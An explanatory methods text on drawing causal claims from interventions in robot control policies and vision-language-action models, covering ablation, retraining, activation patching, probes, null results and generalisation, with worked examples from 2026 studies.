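For a robot, the treatment is whether the edit is on, and L is the state in between. Suppose the robot leans after step 1 with probability 10% if the edit is off and 30% if it is on. At step 2, a leaning robot falls with probability 10% without the edit and 50% with it. An upright robot falls with probability 0% and 5%. The g-formula gives:

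| Edit at step 1 | Edit at step 2 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1% |
| On | Off | 3% |
| Off | On | 9.5% |
| On | On | 18.5% |

The total effect is 17.5 percentage points, which is the sum of the "blip" effects at the two steps. A blip effect, as Robins defines it, is the effect of a treatment when no more treatment follows, which here means a pulse followed by release. The blip effect is 2 points at step 1 and 15.5 points at step 2, after an edited first step. These add up to the total for the same reason that the terms of the performance difference lemma do. The one-step estimate uses the unedited 10% chance of leaning at both steps and gives 2 + 8.5 = 10.5 points, so changed states contribute the other 7.

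The controlled direct effect is the effect of a treatment when an intermediate variable, or mediator, is held at a chosen value. With the robot's lean as the mediator, this effect is 5 points for an upright robot and 40 for a leaning one. Subtracting either from the total effect of 17.5 points leaves 12.5 or −22.5 points, neither of which measures the effect of the changed lean. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2012) advises against this subtraction because the direct effect may depend on the chosen value. It proposes a standardised direct effect, which draws the mediator from the same fixed distribution with and without the treatment. Comparing two policies on one set of saved robot states likewise keeps the distribution of states fixed.

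A natural direct effect instead sets the mediator to the value it would have had without the treatment. Here it is 8.5 points, the difference between the 9.5% and 1% rows. In longer rollouts, the edit usually changes other variables, such as the body's velocity, that affect both the mediator (the lean) and the outcome (the fall). *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains that such a variable, called a recanting witness, generally makes the natural effect impossible to identify from data.

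In a simulator, the researcher can record the lean in the intact run and impose it on the intervened run from the same start. The velocity then comes from the intervened run and the lean from the intact one. Didelez and colleagues regard the effect as undefined in such cases because it is unclear which run's velocity to use. The simulator can run either version, but the researcher still has to choose one and check that the combination of velocity and lean is physically possible.

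Observational studies of mediation need strong assumptions. *Does weight mediate the effect of smoking on coronary heart disease?* estimates that smoking 20 cigarettes a day raises the risk of heart disease over 11 years by 1.91 percentage points directly and lowers it by 0.02 points through body weight. Such estimates can be wrong if an unmeasured factor influences both weight and heart disease, or if the statistical models are misspecified.

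A simulator makes several of these assumptions unnecessary. The researcher sets the edit, so no hidden cause can influence both the edit and the outcome. The researcher can also restore a saved state and run it with and without the edit, even in situations where recordings might contain only one of the two. The simulator computes the next state, so the researcher doesn't need a statistical model of how states follow one another. The saved state must still be complete, and the results apply to a physical robot only to the extent that the simulator's physics matches the robot's.

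On a physical robot, a script can switch the edit on or off at random before each action chunk, which makes the rollout a sequentially randomised trial. The probability of switching it on can depend on the robot's state, for instance to test the edit more often near a grasp, provided the script records the state and the probability. But using these mixed rollouts to estimate the effect of leaving the edit on throughout requires a model or a lot of data, so the researcher should also run some complete rollouts with the edit always on and others with it always off.

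## How strong a causal claim the results allow

Suppose a walking robot falls more often when a researcher holds a group of units at their average values. In the conditions tested, the intervention changed the robot's behaviour. It takes more evidence to say that the network needs the units to balance, that they carry the body's roll rate, or that other walking policies work the same way. The table lists five claims, with wording for an invented study of sideways pushes:

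| Claim | Evidence needed | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention changes behaviour | Paired rollouts of the intact and intervened policy | "Holding these units at their averages lowered recovery from 95% to 60%." |
| This network needs the component | A similar loss with several ordinary replacement values, and a smaller loss after equally large edits elsewhere | "This network relies on the units' normal variation to recover from sideways pushes." |
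| The component's activity is enough to produce the behaviour | Writing in the activity produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur, and other activity of the same size doesn't | "Writing in the units' activity from a recovery makes this network take a wide step." |
| The component carries a named variable | Changing only that variable shifts behaviour by the predicted amount, and changing related quantities doesn't | "The units carry roll rate, which this network uses to place its feet." |
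| The same holds elsewhere | The whole procedure, repeated on independently trained policies and on a robot | "We found such units in nine of ten training runs, and holding them at their averages had the same effect on the robot." |

Necessity and sufficiency can hold separately. If two components can each trigger the wide step on their own, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A balance signal may be necessary for a jump without being sufficient to start one.

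### Need: removing a component or retraining without it

Even when removing a component makes a policy fail completely, the policy may be able to do without it. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, blocked attention in π0.5, which means that they stopped some tokens from reading others. The table shows success in 200 rollouts per condition on LIBERO's suite of long tasks:

| Blocked connection | Success |
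|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| Between image and text tokens | 0.0% |
| From text tokens to action tokens | 39.0% |
| Both | 71.5% |

π0.5 succeeded in most rollouts with both connections blocked, so it can do these tasks without image and text tokens exchanging information, although the second row alone would suggest that it can't. One explanation is that blocking this exchange gives the text tokens unusual activations that mislead the action expert, and the second block stops the expert from reading them. Shi and colleagues describe their results as showing what is necessary under a particular intervention, and any claim that a connection is necessary should include that qualification.

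Removing a component after training tests whether the trained policy relies on it, while retraining without the component tests whether the task requires it. Suppose a policy responds to the average of two equally good roll-rate sensors. Setting one reading to zero after training halves the response. A policy retrained without that sensor would learn to give the other one twice the weight, and would perform almost as well as the original.

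The five restricted locomotion controllers in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, from October 2026, are an example of retraining. The policy outputs 25 numbers in five groups for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and a conventional controller turns them into joint torques. Holding one group neutral throughout training let the other four adapt. The table shows how much average survival fell over 60 combinations of push direction and strength:

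| Group held neutral | Loss in survival |
|---|---|
| Foothold adjustments | 10.83 points |
| Body velocity | 2.37 points |
| Foot forces | 1.50 points |
| Gait timing | 1.12 points |
| Body height | 0.57 points |

Three versions of the full policy, trained with different random seeds, had a standard deviation of 1.15 points. If the restricted policies vary as much, the difference between two single policies has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Because three seeds give only a rough estimate of this variation, a difference must exceed about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level, and only the loss for footholds is that large.

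The study supports the claim that foothold adjustments are hard to replace in this controller, but it doesn't show that the robot can ignore the other groups. The effects of foot forces and body height changed sign with the direction of the push, so they partly cancel in the average. The neutral settings also leave default behavior in place. Without learned foothold adjustments, the robot still chooses footholds by a fixed rule, and with neutral forces, each standing leg still has a target of 125 newtons.

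The researchers didn't remove any group from a finished policy. If they had, a large loss in performance after removal and a small one after retraining without the group would mean that the original policy relied on the group but that the group was replaceable. A small loss after removal and a large one after retraining would suggest that the group mainly helps during training, or that the retraining went badly, because the retrained network could in principle have learned the same weights as the original network with the group removed.

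Retraining works best for parts that the designer can specify in advance, such as a group of outputs, a sensor or a recurrent layer. It makes little sense for a single hidden unit, because another unit will learn the same function during training. Guan and colleagues' humanoid fell whenever they reset its memory, which shows that the trained network relies on memory, but a network trained without memory might still learn to walk.

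### Sufficiency: part of a memory, written in once

Injecting activations at every step can produce a behaviour just by replaying the donor's actions. Writing in a state once, at the start of a run, avoids this because the policy must then choose every action itself.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, ran such a test on a recurrent network that navigates mazes of 10 by 10 cells. The network receives input from only the 3 by 3 cells around its position and moves up, down, left or right. After reaching the goal, it starts again in the same maze with its memory intact. It typically explores for about 250 steps before it settles on an efficient route, and its memory state then goes through the same loop on every trip.

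The researchers looked for directions in the memory that correlate strongly with the shape of the route. They took a memory state h* from a settled run, expressed it in coordinates along these directions, kept the K coordinates with the strongest correlations and replaced the rest with noise:

z = A h*, z′ = (z₁, …, z_K, noise), h₀ = A⁺ z′.

A converts the memory state into the new coordinates, and A⁺ converts it back. The network then started an episode with h₀ as its memory:

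| Starting memory | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty | about 250 steps |
| Complete settled state | about 50 steps |
| Top coordinates kept, the rest random | about 50 steps |
| Top coordinates random, the rest kept | about 250 steps |

The last row is the negative control. Without it, the third row could mean that any large part of a settled state gives the network a head start.

The top coordinates are enough to give this network a head start. It needs them for that head start but not for solving the maze, since it still finds a route after exploring. The results therefore support a narrower claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that these coordinates are both necessary and sufficient for optimal control. The results also don't establish the paper's claim that the other coordinates are causally irrelevant. The network updates its memory at every step, so initial noise may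 fade before those coordinates matter. Randomising them throughout the episode would test this.

Another useful control would be to start the network with a settled state from a different maze. If this also shortened the search, the top coordinates might only switch the network from exploring to following a route, without specifying which route.

The maze agent has no momentum and only four possible moves, so the result may not carry over to robots. In a comparable test on a walking robot, researchers would take part of the recurrent state from a run where the robot is recovering from a push, copy it once into an undisturbed run, and see whether the robot takes the wide recovery step.

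### Null results and redundancy

When Grant and colleagues ablated single sparse-autoencoder features, success didn't change in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. They consider this consistent with several features carrying the same concept. In the action pathways of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, ablation reduced success by 50 points or more in at least 40% of feature-task combinations at most layers. Losses that large occurred in fewer than 10% of combinations at almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's action expert.

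A null result can also mean that the feature is inactive in that task or that feedback corrected the change. Ablating features together can help to separate these explanations. For features A and B, the interaction is

loss without both − (loss without A + loss without B).

Suppose success is 90% with the intact policy, 88% without A, 89% without B and 40% without both. The losses are 2, 1 and 50 points, so the interaction, the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses, is 47 points. If removing random pairs with similar activity does much less damage, A and B can probably each compensate for the loss of the other. The interaction can also be negative, as when Shi and colleagues' second block undid most of the damage from the first.

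There are usually too many pairs of features to test them all. Grant and colleagues' autoencoders allow 64 active features at a time, which makes 2,016 pairs. Ablating a large group and then splitting it in half also works poorly, because if features are redundant, ablating either half alone may have no effect. It is better to ablate the whole group and restore one feature at a time. If restoring either A or B alone brings the behaviour back, each is enough to produce it while the rest of the group is ablated.

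A null result becomes a positive claim only with an equivalence bound. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the largest change that would be too small to matter, for example 5 percentage points of success. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5, the researcher can conclude that the effect is smaller than that, with each limit tested at the 5% level. For n pairs with a share L lost and a share G gained, the interval is approximately

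G − L ± 1.645 √{ [L + G − (L − G)²] / n }.

With 6 lost and 4 gained pairs out of 200, the 90% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from −3.6 to +1.6 points, which is within the equivalence bound. With 2 lost and 1 gained out of 50, it runs from −7.7 to +3.7 points, which is not. Neither difference is statistically significant, but only the larger experiment supports a claim of equivalence.

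Controllers can succeed equally often and still move the robot differently. All five restricted Go2 controllers survived undisturbed walking, but three of them, those with neutral footholds, body velocity or gait timing, used less mechanical effort than the full controller. The controller with neutral footholds had the lowest torques of all but survived pushes much less often. Testing only undisturbed walking would have made this restriction look like an improvement. The effort figures come from only five episodes per controller, and walking speeds differed somewhat.

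A researcher can report a null result as "removing the feature changed success by less than 5 points in undisturbed trials". To claim that behaviour stayed the same, the researcher also needs bounds on the changes in time, path and effort, and trials with disturbances.

### Information that is present but may not be used

Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, trained a linear probe to read the requested object from OpenVLA's activations. They kept the camera image fixed and changed only the requested object, for example from a black bowl to a ramekin. The probe identified the requested object every time, but the action changed noticeably in only 6.8% of 600 cases. They counted a change as noticeable if it was larger than 95% of the changes caused by rewording the instruction. By this definition, 5% of rewordings also cause a noticeable change, so naming a different object changed the action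 noticeably only slightly more often than rewording did.

The probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but it doesn't show that the policy uses it. Its perfect score is unsurprising because the instruction names the object. A probe on activations computed from the text alone did just as well.

The researchers then tried patching. In 100 cases, they copied layer-16 activations from a run with the new instruction into a run with the original one:

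| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Noticeable changes caused by the new instruction | 8% |
| Noticeable changes caused by the patch | 7% |
| Patches that moved the action towards the new instruction's action | 37% |
| Average distance from the original action to the new instruction's action | 1.290 |
| Average distance from the original action to the patched action | 1.135 |
| Average distance from the patched action to the new instruction's action | 1.344 |

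Jin and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and decline to conclude that OpenVLA's action decoder ignores the representation. They are right to be cautious, because the new instruction causes a noticeable change in only 8% of cases. Even a perfect patch would score about 8%, so a score of 7% can't show that the patch failed. The distances are more informative. The patch moved the action almost as far as the new instruction did, but left it slightly further from the intended action than it was before patching.

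A better test would use only cases in which the new instruction clearly changes the action. It would also need a positive control. If the prompts have equal length, patching all positions at layer 16 for every action token should reproduce the new instruction's action exactly. If it doesn't, the patching code has a bug.

To show that a component carries a named variable, the researcher needs to test a prediction that would fail if the component carried a related variable instead. Suppose some units in a walking policy seem to carry forward speed. If they do, then while the robot walks at 2 metres per second, replacing their activity with their activity at 1 metre per second should have about the same effect as subtracting 1 metre per second from the speed reading. Step frequency usually rises with speed, so the researcher should also compare runs at the same speed but different step frequencies.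 If the units' activity differs between these runs, they carry something other than forward speed, or something in addition to it.

### Do vision-language-action models use the instruction?

Four studies from 2026 seem to give different answers:

| Study | What changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wulff and Cangelosi | Words in the instruction, with patches in the action expert | Loss on single recorded steps | π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both respond, especially to reversed directions |
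| Jin and colleagues | The requested object, with the same image | Noticeable change in one action | 6.8% for OpenVLA, 42.7% for Octo, another open policy |
| Grant and colleagues | Empty instruction | Success in rollouts | π0.5 falls from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal |
| Shi and colleagues | Action tokens can't read text | Success in rollouts | π0.5 goes from 96.0% to 96.5% on LIBERO-Goal |

The task explains some of the variation. The tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. In LIBERO-Object the scene gives clues about the task, and π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of rollouts even with an empty instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies need language mainly when the scene is ambiguous.

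The effect of an intervention also depends on the model. On LIBERO-Object, an empty instruction lowered success from 100% to 96% in OpenVLA-OFT and from 89.2% to 0% in SmolVLA. In another SmolVLA checkpoint, trained for the MetaWorld benchmark, success on easy tasks fell only from 85% to 82%. Dependence on language can therefore vary within a single architecture.

The starkest contrast in the table comes from when the intervention was applied. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 didn't need access to the text while generating actions, but success fell to 11.5% when Shi and colleagues blocked the earlier exchange between image and text tokens. This is probably because the image tokens already contain the relevant part of the instruction when the action expert processes them. A researcher who tried only the later block would wrongly conclude that language is irrelevant on this suite, even though π0.5 almost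 always fails there without an instruction.

A causal claim can depend just as much on what the intervention removes. When Shi and colleagues blocked attention from OpenVLA's action tokens to the text tokens, success fell to 0% on all four suites. But in the STAGE experiments, a blank instruction left OpenVLA's action close to the original in 91% of cases. The attention block cuts off the whole prompt, including the fixed wording around the instruction, so it may break the policy in ways that removing the instruction alone would not. The studies also used different checkpoints, and STAGE measured single actions, which may miss effects that build up over a rollout.

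Finally, a policy can respond to words without following them. Wulff and Cangelosi use this distinction to explain why their results differ from those of Grant and colleagues. Their own method detects whether altered words change the computation, while success rates measure whether the robot still completes the task. Wulff and Cangelosi found that naming an object absent from the scene had relatively little effect. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 rollouts.

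The results for π0.5 are compatible with the claim that, on LIBERO-Goal, the policy needs the instruction to select the task but doesn't need direct access to the text while generating actions. None of the four studies supports the broader claim that VLAs understand instructions, or that they ignore them.

### Other checkpoints, simulators and robots

Most intervention studies examine one trained checkpoint per model. If a researcher finds the same effect in three out of three independently trained policies, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of training runs that produce it is only 37%. With ten out of ten, it is 74%. Unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another, so the researcher has to repeat both the search for the component and the intervention in each policy.

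Effects under a single condition are especially likely to vary between checkpoints. The three full Go2 policies had very similar average survival, but their survival rates for leftward pushes of 4 metres per second had a standard deviation of 14.7 points. If an ablation involves retraining, a 15-point drop in survival under that push could therefore be an ordinary difference between training runs. If the researcher instead removes a component from a finished policy, the comparison is valid for that policy, but another policy may respond quite differently.

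Simulators add uncertainty because they simplify friction and the contact between foot and ground. A lesion that slightly delays a step may cause a slip on a simulated floor but not on a real one. The researcher can vary friction, contact stiffness and the simulation's time step to check whether the effect keeps its sign and approximate size. If the effect appears at only one friction value, the claim should mention that value.

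Simulated pushes can be unrealistic too. The Go2 study applied each push as an instant change in the body's velocity. For the 15-kilogram robot, a change of 2 metres per second is equivalent to a force of 150 newtons for 0.2 seconds. The researchers repeated the tests with such forces and found similar trends, but only for the full controller, so they didn't check whether the ranking of the five groups stays the same. Their pushes also didn't directly rotate the body, and pushes that rotate it might make other groups more important.

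Hardware trials test the whole chain, but usually on a narrow set of cases. An appropriate claim from Grant and colleagues' trials would be "the injection had the same effect in one fine-tuned π0.5 on a UR10e arm, for two tasks". The trials leave open whether the injection does more than play back a recording.
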